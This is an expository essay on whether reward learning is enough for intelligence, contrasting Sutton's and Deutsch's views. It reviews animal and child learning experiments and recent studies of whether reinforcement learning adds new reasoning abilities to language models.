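The best evidence that brains learn from reward comes from dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release the chemical dopamine over wide areas. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired in a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

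This pattern matches the temporal-difference algorithm, which Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The algorithm learns a value function by calculating an error at each step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $V_{\text{now}}$ is the total future reward the learner predicted before the step, and $V_{\text{next}}$ is the total it predicts afterwards. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, $\gamma = 1$. Before training, the learner predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 1. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If no juice comes, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

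The algorithm also explains an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether dopamine causes the learning by activating rats' dopamine neurons with light pulses when the fully predicted reward arrived. Those rats did learn about the second cue.

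Schultz and colleagues report that between 55 and 80 per cent of dopamine neurons respond in these ways, and respond similarly to apple and juice. This fits Sutton's idea that reward is a single number. But Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) found that dopamine neurons in mice have different break-even points for the amount of water received, so together they may represent a range of possible rewards and not just the average. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) argue that dopamine signals better fit a different theory, in which an animal looks back from a reward to find what caused it.

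Even on the original interpretation, these recordings show only that brains compute something very like a quantity from reinforcement learning, not how much of what people know depends on it. For example, a physicist's dopamine neurons may well fire when an experiment goes better than expected, but that firing doesn't contain a theory of why it did.

### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 the American psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found none until day 11. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows that by day 12 the third group performed as well as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use what they knew.

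Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the common claim that these experiments prove that learning needs no reinforcement. Getting out of the maze, for example, may have been rewarding for the rats. Ormrod (2008) notes that the unfed rats improved somewhat even before any food appeared, as they would with a weak reward of this kind. The famous comparison also combines groups from two separate studies. A weak reward less easily explains why the rats improved so much overnight after one meal, unless the food made them act on habits they had already formed.

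Reinforcement learning researchers can accept Tolman's conclusion anyway. It is a problem only for "model-free" methods, which learn how good each action is without learning where it leads. They resemble the stimulus–response theories of Tolman's day, which *Goals and Habits in the Brain* compares to a telephone switchboard connecting sensations to movements. In the simplest temporal-difference method, the value of the food spreads back by one choice point per run. A rat that learned this way would improve its last choice after day 11 and the one before it after day 12, and the first of the fourteen choices would gain no value until day 24. (Some versions give credit to the whole route at once, but they also give credit to any wrong turns along the way.)

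A "model-based" agent can learn which action leads where without any reward. Once it finds food, it can work backwards through its model and revise every choice before its next run. Sutton himself proposed a system of this kind, called Dyna, around 1990. So latent learning, as psychologists call it, is evidence against Thorndike's law of effect as a complete theory of learning, but not against *Reward is enough*, which allows an agent to learn from everything it observes. On this account, though, the food gave the rats a reason to use their knowledge of the maze but was not the source of that knowledge.

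Neuroscientists can now observe the brain learning without reward. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) had mice run through virtual corridors whose walls showed different natural textures, such as leaves. Some mice could get water in one of the corridors, while others saw the same textures but never got any. The researchers recorded up to 90,000 neurons at a time. In both groups, many more neurons in the visual areas nearest the midline of the brain came to respond mainly to one corridor or the other. This did not happen in mice that saw only gratings on the walls. Towards the front of the visual cortex, neural responses changed only in the rewarded mice, which developed a signal there that predicted the water.

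The main comparison involved only four rewarded and nine unrewarded mice, but the researchers went on to test a prediction based on the result. They predicted that mice that had already explored the corridors would learn a rewarded task faster, and they did. In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, mice that had simply heard the relevant sounds beforehand also learned to sort them faster.

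Pretraining in mice resembles pretraining in language models in that exposure without reward makes later learning from reward quicker. But a mouse learns what the walls look like, whereas a language model learns to produce text that people wrote. Sutton regards the first kind of learning as basic to all animals and denies that the second occurs in nature, so he can accept these results without changing his mind about language models.

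It is less clear how good a model rats build. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and offered them 18 new paths arranged like the rays of the sun. Of 53 rats, 19 (36 per cent) chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected by chance for each of the 12 paths that counted. Tolman took this as evidence of a "cognitive map". But Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, examined 47 such experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found that animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of them. They more often chose paths next to the old route. Tolman had also put a lamp behind the food, and the rats may simply have headed for the lamp.

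This is compatible with latent learning, since a rat can know which turn leads where without being able to work out a shortcut. But it suggests that Tolman's rat experiments are weak evidence for the richer kind of model, which would let an animal work out things it has never experienced.

### How children find causes

Young children seem to look for explanations. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious Fun*, showed preschoolers a box with two levers. In one condition, the child and the experimenter pressed both levers together and two toys popped up, so the child couldn't tell which lever did what. In other conditions, the child saw what each lever did separately. The experimenter then put a new box beside the old one and left the child to play. Children who had seen what each lever did preferred the new box, as children usually do with a new toy, but those who had only seen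 the levers pressed together spent more of their time on the old one.

Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Schulz (2011) extended this work with a machine that lit up when certain beads touched it. Children who had learned that only some beads worked then received two beads joined together. Many pulled them apart and tried each separately. When the beads could not be separated, some children stood the pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine, although nobody had shown them how.

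A curiosity reward might explain the interest in the old box, because an agent rewarded for improving its predictions also has more to gain from a toy it can't yet predict. Standing the beads on end is harder to explain by past rewards. The child had to see that the pair left a question open and think of an action that would answer it.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik studied how children draw conclusions from such evidence. In her experiments, a machine lights up and plays music when a "blicket" is on it, and the child has to say which blocks are blickets. In one experiment, Gopnik and colleagues (2001) put block B on the machine three times, and the machine lit up twice. For some children, it lit up only when block A was on the machine too. For others, B was always alone. A learner that only counted how often B and the light went together would treat these cases alike. Children as young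 as three tended to say that B was a blicket only in the second case.

David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik (2004) tested whether four-year-olds also take account of how common blickets are. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all blocks are blickets, and blocks A and B together set off the machine. At least one must be a blicket, and the probability that B is one becomes

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{2-p}$$

If A then sets off the machine alone, A is enough to explain the earlier result, and the probability that B is a blicket returns to $p$. With 2 blickets in every 12 blocks, that probability rises from 0.17 to 0.55 and then falls back to 0.17. With 10 in 12, it rises from 0.83 to 0.86 and then falls back to 0.83. In line with this pattern, the children mostly said that B was not a blicket when blickets were rare, and mostly said that it was when they were common.

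These results show that small children reason about causes remarkably well, but they support Deutsch less than they might appear to. The children already knew that blickets make the machine go, so they only had to decide which blocks were blickets, not invent the idea of a blicket. Deutsch says Bayesian updating can make this kind of choice among existing guesses.

### Whether copying requires understanding

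When Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without being shown how. An infant may want to make the same sound as its mother, but it never gets an example of the muscle movements that produce it. Patel mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction.

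Songbirds support Sutton's point about muscles. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, usually its father's, and then practises for weeks until its own song is similar. It has to discover by trial and error how to produce the notes, but it gets the target from another bird, and a finch that grows up without a tutor sings abnormally. Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) distorted what finches heard of their own singing. The birds' dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when a syllable that was often distorted was left unchanged, even though no food was involved. So these birds seem to use a reward-like signal to judge how well they are singing a song they copied. If finches count, Sutton is wrong to say that no basic animal learning process is imitation.

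Deutsch claims almost the opposite, that nobody can copy a complicated skill without guessing what each action is for. He accepts that apes copy some actions through inborn mechanisms, but says these work only for fairly simple behaviour.

An experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff (1995) supports him. Toddlers of 18 months watched an adult try to pull apart a toy dumbbell and fail because his hands slipped. When given the toy, these toddlers pulled it apart about as often as toddlers who had seen the adult succeed. They copied what he was trying to do, although they had never seen him do it.

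A comparison of chimpanzees and children is more awkward for Deutsch. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), young chimpanzees from an African sanctuary and children aged three and four watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some of the steps were useless, such as tapping the top of the box and pulling back a bolt (Bownds, 2006, *What makes young kids different from young chimps?*). The chimpanzees copied the useless steps when the box was opaque, but left them out when it was transparent and they could see which steps mattered. The children copied the useless steps with both boxes. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) reports a similar difference, with chimpanzees mainly reproducing the results of what they saw and children often reproducing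 the actions.

If imitation depends on understanding what each step is for, we would expect the children, not the chimpanzees, to drop the useless steps. Deutsch could reply that the chimpanzees were working out a simple box for themselves, while the children had guessed at a different purpose. The children may have assumed that the adult had a reason for tapping the box, or that tapping it was part of the game. Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) found that children kept copying useless steps even after being told to leave out anything silly, so wanting to please the adult does not seem to be the whole explanation.

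This reply may well be right, but it makes Deutsch's claim hard to test. If a child who skips a step has understood its purpose, and a child who copies it has guessed at some other purpose, no result could count against the claim. That makes the explanation easy to vary, which Deutsch himself considers a flaw.

Henrich's example suggests why copying without understanding can be better. If people preparing food left out every step whose purpose they couldn't see, some of them would be poisoned. Deutsch's claim is more plausible in a weaker form. A child learning to soak a root doesn't need to know that soaking removes a poison, but does need to realise that the water matters and the teacher's humming doesn't. The child is then guessing the purpose of the action, which falls far short of explaining why it works.

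### Whether rewards harm creative thinking

Deutsch cites no experiments for his claim that external rewards are poison to creative thought, but psychologists have debated a similar claim for fifty years. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) chose nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens out during free play and measured how long each child drew. The children who had expected a certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with about 17 per cent for those who got nothing and 18 per cent for those who got a surprise certificate. Judges also rated the pictures drawn for a promised certificate as worse.

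A simple theory of reinforcement predicts that certificates for drawing make a child draw more and that the effect wears off when the certificates stop, not that the child ends up drawing less than before. Since the surprise certificate did no harm, the drop seems to have come from how the children interpreted the offer. A child may reason that adults offer prizes for things nobody would do otherwise. A sophisticated reward maximiser could draw the same conclusion, so the result is stronger evidence against Thorndike's theory than against Sutton's.

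Later reviews disagreed about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments and concluded that reward does not reduce people's interest overall. They found that praise increased it, and that the only harm, a small one, came from promising people a tangible reward simply for doing a task. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies and concluded that tangible rewards do substantial harm. They measured it in standard deviations, using how much people went on with an activity once they were free to stop:

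| What people received | Effect on later free choice |
|---|---|
| Reward for taking part | −0.40 |
| Reward for finishing | −0.36 |
| Reward for doing well | −0.28 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person did about as much as someone at the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. Much of the disagreement was about which studies to combine. Deci and his colleagues complained that Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose. But both reviews found that praise helps and that paying people just for taking part in something they enjoy does not.

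An experiment by Barry Schwartz (1982) bears more directly on Deutsch's claim about thinking than the two reviews, which measured interest. Students pressed two buttons to move a light across a grid, and earned a reward for any sequence with exactly four presses of each. There are 70 such sequences, but the students soon settled on one or a few and repeated them. When Schwartz later asked people to discover the rules behind rewards of this kind, those who had already been trained to earn them did worse than beginners. Practising one solution may explain some of this, since it can narrow people's thinking even without a reward.

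Kristin Byron and Shalini Khazanchi (2012) reviewed 60 studies of rewards and creativity. Rewards for finishing a task or performing well slightly reduced creative performance, but rewards for being creative tended to increase it, especially when people had useful feedback and some choice about what to do. So "poison" is too strong a word for rewards. Deutsch might answer that he was describing minds whose decisions are dominated by rewards and punishments, and that a student who wins a small prize is not in that position. That is true, but it means the experiments provide little evidence for or against his claim.

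### From brains to machines

Sutton and Deutsch both draw conclusions about machines from their beliefs about living minds, but the experiments don't establish either man's claim. Sutton told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. Squirrels and people may share dopamine neurons, however, and still differ in whatever makes science possible. Deutsch writes that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. Even if children learn by conjecture, though, a machine might reach the same explanations by another method.

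The evidence is more useful for ruling out claims of impossibility. A brain that learned everything from reward would show that reward can be enough, but every animal in these experiments also had inborn abilities and learned from experiences that brought no reward. Children who invent a test show that a physical system can do so, but not what training would produce such a system.

The results on motivation are especially hard to apply to programs. Promising a certificate seems to make children who already enjoy drawing enjoy it less, but an untrained network has no enjoyment to reduce. Schwartz's result is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on feelings. Any learner that earns a reward by repeating what worked may try fewer alternatives, and researchers can measure this in a program by comparing the range of solutions it finds before and after training.

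## Experiments on whether reward training creates new abilities

A program that earns reward for getting closer to a goal may stop trying the things that would take it there. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from those with the highest scores. In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it scored higher the further it finished from where other robots had ended up:

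$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's finishing point, and $\mu_1$ to $\mu_m$ are the nearest finishing points of other robots, including earlier robots kept in an archive. The score did not depend on where the exit was.

The harder of two mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit to find the way through. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 3, no better than scoring the robots at random, which solved it in 4. Novelty search and rewarding closeness both always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and rewarding closeness about 56,000.

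This supports Deutsch's claim that a fixed objective can shut out the ideas needed to reach it. But novelty search also uses a fixed score, and it worked partly because the maze's walls left the robots few new places to go. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could score well by going in a slightly different direction from the others. Novelty search solved this open maze in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Researchers have since mostly combined the two approaches, looking for many kinds of behaviour and the best example of each. Rewarding a language model for novelty is more like the open maze, because the model could keep producing new nonsense indefinitely.

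### Counting success over many attempts

Language models already have a large stock of behaviour from pre-training when reward training begins. The dispute about them is whether the reward adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

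$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a model's score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reward training, solves each problem with probability 0.02. After training, it solves 60 per cent of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
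| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But training has also left it unable to solve 40 per cent of the problems, and the base model does better with 46 or more attempts.

### Where base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used six sets of maths problems, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, a competition for strong American school students, and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. On every set, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. Programming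 problems and maths problems with diagrams gave the same pattern.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems and tested it on others of the same kind as training went on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems with enough attempts. The version trained with reward solved 19, all of them among the 23.

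Yue and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes it possible for a language model to learn from reward, but also limits what it can learn that way. A Go program can learn from scratch because it chooses among at most a few hundred moves, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. After pre-training, nearly all the model's attempts resemble what it learned in pre-training, and any that differ greatly are likely to be nonsense.

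Supervised training had a different effect. When a Qwen model learned to reproduce worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, its score rose at every number of attempts. This result challenges Sutton's view that learning by example produces little that is both new and good. He could answer that the methods were new only to the Qwen model, and that R1 had itself undergone a great deal of reinforcement learning.

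*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in tasks that require a series of actions. It compared 14 base models with the finished versions that companies had released. One task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find a product that matches a description. Given 128 attempts at each WebShop task, the base version of Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, failed every attempt on 12 per cent of the tasks, and the finished version did so on 44 per cent. The finished version solved 26 per cent of the tasks every time, whereas the base version solved none of them every time. This result looks much like the worked example above.

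The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward, because the companies have not fully disclosed their training methods, which can include supervised learning. But Oh and colleagues found a loss of range when they applied reinforcement learning to a single task themselves. They reduced this loss by making the model's attempts more random on hard problems and less random on easy ones, which also improved its accuracy on a single attempt. So at least some of the loss comes from current training methods rather than from learning by reward itself.

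### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Their method, ProRL, trains a model for much longer and includes several measures to keep its answers varied. They reported that a small model trained this way could solve problems that it had failed before the training, no matter how many attempts they gave it.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including Liu, put this to a harder test. They gave the starting model and ProRL models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, depending on the test, at each of about 3,400 questions. In one hard kind of puzzle, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every puzzle of this kind. On three other kinds of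 puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Across all the questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

Some of these gains and losses must be luck, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. But luck does not easily explain why losses were more than three times as common as gains.

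*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that reward training can lower a model's overall score at 256 attempts even if the model has learned something new. Training continues to reinforce answers to problems the model can already solve, which makes its attempts less varied. When the researchers trained only on the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, the overall score rose above the base model's.

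The study also found that during training the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. This is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems. A model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. The base model would therefore have solved some of the problems it had failed if it had been given more attempts.

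### Combining old skills into new ones

Experiments with invented tasks make it easier to tell what a model already knew. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that change strings of letters. For example, one might reverse a string and another double its last letter, so applying both in turn to "cat" gives "tacc". They taught a model the single functions by supervised learning, then rewarded it for correct answers on combinations of two. It learned to handle pairs it had not seen, and chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills.

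Supervised training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues explain in a blog post that rewarding the model for single functions did not teach it to combine them either. They also argue that the tasks on which RLVR seems to add nothing are mainly ones where the base model already does well with several attempts, which leaves little room for a new skill to show.

Other researchers have had less success. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reward training on separate maths skills rarely taught models to combine them, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their work. It reports that reward training extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first been given worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it did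 not improve, even though it had the separate skills, possibly because a model that has never combined skills almost never solves a five-part problem and so gets almost no rewards to learn from.

The clearest evidence for a new ability comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pre-trained a model from scratch on an invented system of rules for replacing one string with another, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol in at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time would take more tokens than that.

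On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, the model could reliably solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It was rewarded only for writing its steps in the right format and ending with the right symbol. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked the steps and found that the model had started using shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". This shortcut is valid because it combines the two rules, but it was not among the rules the model saw in pre-training. The shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds of training, and the model then reused them on new problems.

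They also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. An attempt can end with the right symbol despite containing an invalid step, and imitation copies that step too. The reward method also learns from failures, so a step that occurs more often in failures than in successes becomes less likely. The method therefore partly serves as criticism, although it doesn't identify what is wrong with the step.

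The hardest problems were hard only because of the length limit, since with enough room a model could solve them by applying the original rules. Training added a shorter route, much as a mathematician proves a lemma once and then uses it without repeating the proof. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits, including some for a type of problem that training had never required.

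*AuXSpec* (2026) reported an equally strong result on a more practical task. It used reward to train a model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. With 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 96.3 per cent and its starting model 85.7 per cent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on 1 that the starting model solved.

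### Lucky guesses and the choice of tasks

The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would therefore solve about 64 per cent of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and more than 99.9 per cent in 8,192. In Wu and colleagues' test on the 2024 AIME, the starting model reached 93.3 per cent with 8,192 attempts and a ProRL model reached 83.3 per cent, both below the rate expected from random guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that measuring the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts mixes ability with chance when $k$ is large and few answers are possible.

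Guessing can also produce the crossing. Reward training makes a model give the same answer more often, so it makes fewer different guesses on problems it cannot solve and is less likely to guess the right answer. The trained model then loses successes that came from luck rather than ability.

Yue and colleagues saw this problem and read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. In school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. For the AIME, the figure was 5 out of 6, leaving out one unclear case. But errors in such solutions are easy to miss. One of the two AIME solutions that they print as correct gives one total as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and a later one as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out and the method is sound, so the right final answer is more than a lucky guess, but the solution is not quite correct.

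Lucky guesses cannot fully explain the crossing, because it also occurs on programming problems, where passing a good set of tests by chance is nearly impossible. The crossing also depends on the task. *INFUSER* (2026) left out multiple-choice questions to limit guessing. Its trained model stayed ahead of the base model for up to 128 attempts on four sets of maths problems, but fell behind after only 4 on a test of general reasoning.

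Reward may add abilities only where pre-training has left gaps, but the evidence for this is mixed. Invented string functions and formal specifications fit the idea, since a base model will have seen few examples of them but a vast amount of school maths. Online shopping fits less well, because few web pages record clicks through a shop, yet Oh and colleagues' base models still overtook the finished ones. Nearly all these experiments also use fairly small models, because researchers need copies from before and after training, and companies rarely release both for their best models. The balance between gains and losses could be different in those models.

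### When a rare success counts as an ability

A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible string of text, including every correct proof and every incorrect one. So in the strictest sense, training can never make a solution possible that was impossible before. We therefore need to decide how often a model must succeed at a task to count as having the ability.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems for which a model's single most likely answer was correct only after a short period of reward training. When its answers were allowed to vary randomly, the base model already solved these problems in about 24 per cent of attempts, and it solved all of them within 64 attempts. The training therefore seems to have made an existing ability more reliable.

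Reliability and ability are much harder to separate when a solution is long. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. It will complete the solution with probability $0.7^{20}$, or about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed 36 per cent of the time. The model can then often complete a solution it almost never completed before, even though it could already do every step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the apparent new abilities in RLVR this way.

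Pass@k also assumes that something other than the model can pick out the right answer. A student who handed in 1,000 different answers to an exam question, one of them correct, would get no credit for knowing it. The same list would be useful if the student were looking for a password and could test each answer on the lock. Likewise, a base model with a reliable checker can be useful for finding solutions even though the model can't solve the problem alone. In Popper's terms, the model supplies the guesses and the checker eliminates the errors. Reward training builds some of the checker's selection into the model, which makes its guesses better on average but less varied.

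Researchers have also looked for new abilities by examining the models' internal activity. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, or patterns of internal activity, that it linked to reasoning, and found 13 whose link was close to zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent arithmetic errors and concluded that training had changed the models' outputs but not these representations. Both could be right, since training might add mechanisms for one purpose and leave others unchanged.

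*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether reward creates new abilities may depend on what the base model can already do. If the model can already produce whole solutions, reward mainly makes it produce them more reliably. If it has only the separate skills those solutions require, reward can sometimes teach it to combine them, provided that an occasional attempt succeeds. A model with neither needs help with intermediate steps. This distinction helps explain most of the results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, if the reward is accurate and frequent enough. However, designing such a reward may require knowing much of the solution.

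### What the results mean for the two accounts

If reward training only made existing abilities more reliable, today's language models would be poor evidence for the reward account, because their abilities would come from human text. But that would not refute the account, since AlphaZero acquired its skill without human examples. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR may fall short because the model does not explore enough, or because it gives one answer and is graded once instead of interacting with the world.

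Deutsch might welcome such a result, because he says updating on experience can only fine-tune existing guesses or choose among them. But the result would not show that the base model has the creativity that reward training lacks. Pre-training also has an objective fixed in advance, and he does not think it produces explanations either.

The experiments on combining skills count against the strong form of Deutsch's claim. Reward training made the shortcut from "bae" to "a" a regular part of how the model solved problems, even though nobody had put it on a list for the model to choose from. Deutsch can answer that the shortcut follows logically from rules the model already had, whereas Newton's theory did not follow from Kepler's laws. That difference is important, but it does not make combination trivial. Verne's southern continent was also a combination, of land, glaciers and drifting ice,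 and he had to guess that they belonged together.

*OMEGA* comes closer to testing for this kind of guess, because some of its maths problems require a different kind of strategy from those that worked in training. In most cases, the models still solved almost none of these problems after reward training. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about what later ones can do. Even these problems had known answers, so a model could earn a reward for finding the new strategy, but not for noticing a better problem to work on.

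## Experiments on whether trained models form explanations

A model can give the right answer without having an explanation, because a rule of thumb may give the same answer, as it did for the two farmers in Greece. To find out what a model has learned, researchers therefore look for situations in which an explanation and a rule of thumb lead to different results. They can change the conditions, as when the farmers moved to Australia, but a model that still succeeds may only have a broader rule of thumb.

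Researchers can also let the learner choose its own experiments. Suppose it must find out whether a force falls with the square or the cube of the distance. Measuring the force a hundred times at the same distance can't distinguish the two, but doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter if it falls with the square and to an eighth if it falls with the cube. A learner that goes straight to the useful measurement seems to have both possibilities in mind. One that tries every setting in turn will also find the answer, so the number of experiments each needs matters.

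Researchers can also look inside the network. They usually fit a probe, a simple formula that estimates some quantity from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues also tested whether the information was used, in a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. When they altered what seemed to be the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

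### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and turned each one into a sequence of positions of the sun and planets. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next position. As in a language model's pre-training, the model received no reward and took no actions, so the experiment tests what a model can learn from prediction rather than from reward.

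In solar systems that were not in its training data, the model accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of what you would get by assuming that the planets stayed where they were. The model was therefore very good at prediction, which is half of what Sutton means by understanding the world.

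In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and the sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had picked up Newtonian mechanics should learn to predict this force from a few examples. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as further training, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies:

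| Galaxy | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \times \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these formulas is Newton's law, and three don't include distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it made up a different law for each galaxy, but that conclusion probably reads too much into the formulas. The galaxies were random samples of 1,000 points from the same test set, with the same physics throughout. The search most likely returned five unrelated formulas because no short formula fits the predictions well. The experiment shows that the model's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the model had other laws of its own.

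A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody can work out the force on it from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including in the training data two of the true forces from every solar system in the test, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

For comparison, they gave a much simpler program the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search recovered Newton's law from this program's predictions in all five galaxies, so the test can be passed. But the program only looks up the two known cases most similar to the new one and combines their forces, and it contains no law. A system can therefore pass by grouping situations according to the right quantities, without having an explanation, so passing the test is less informative than failing it.

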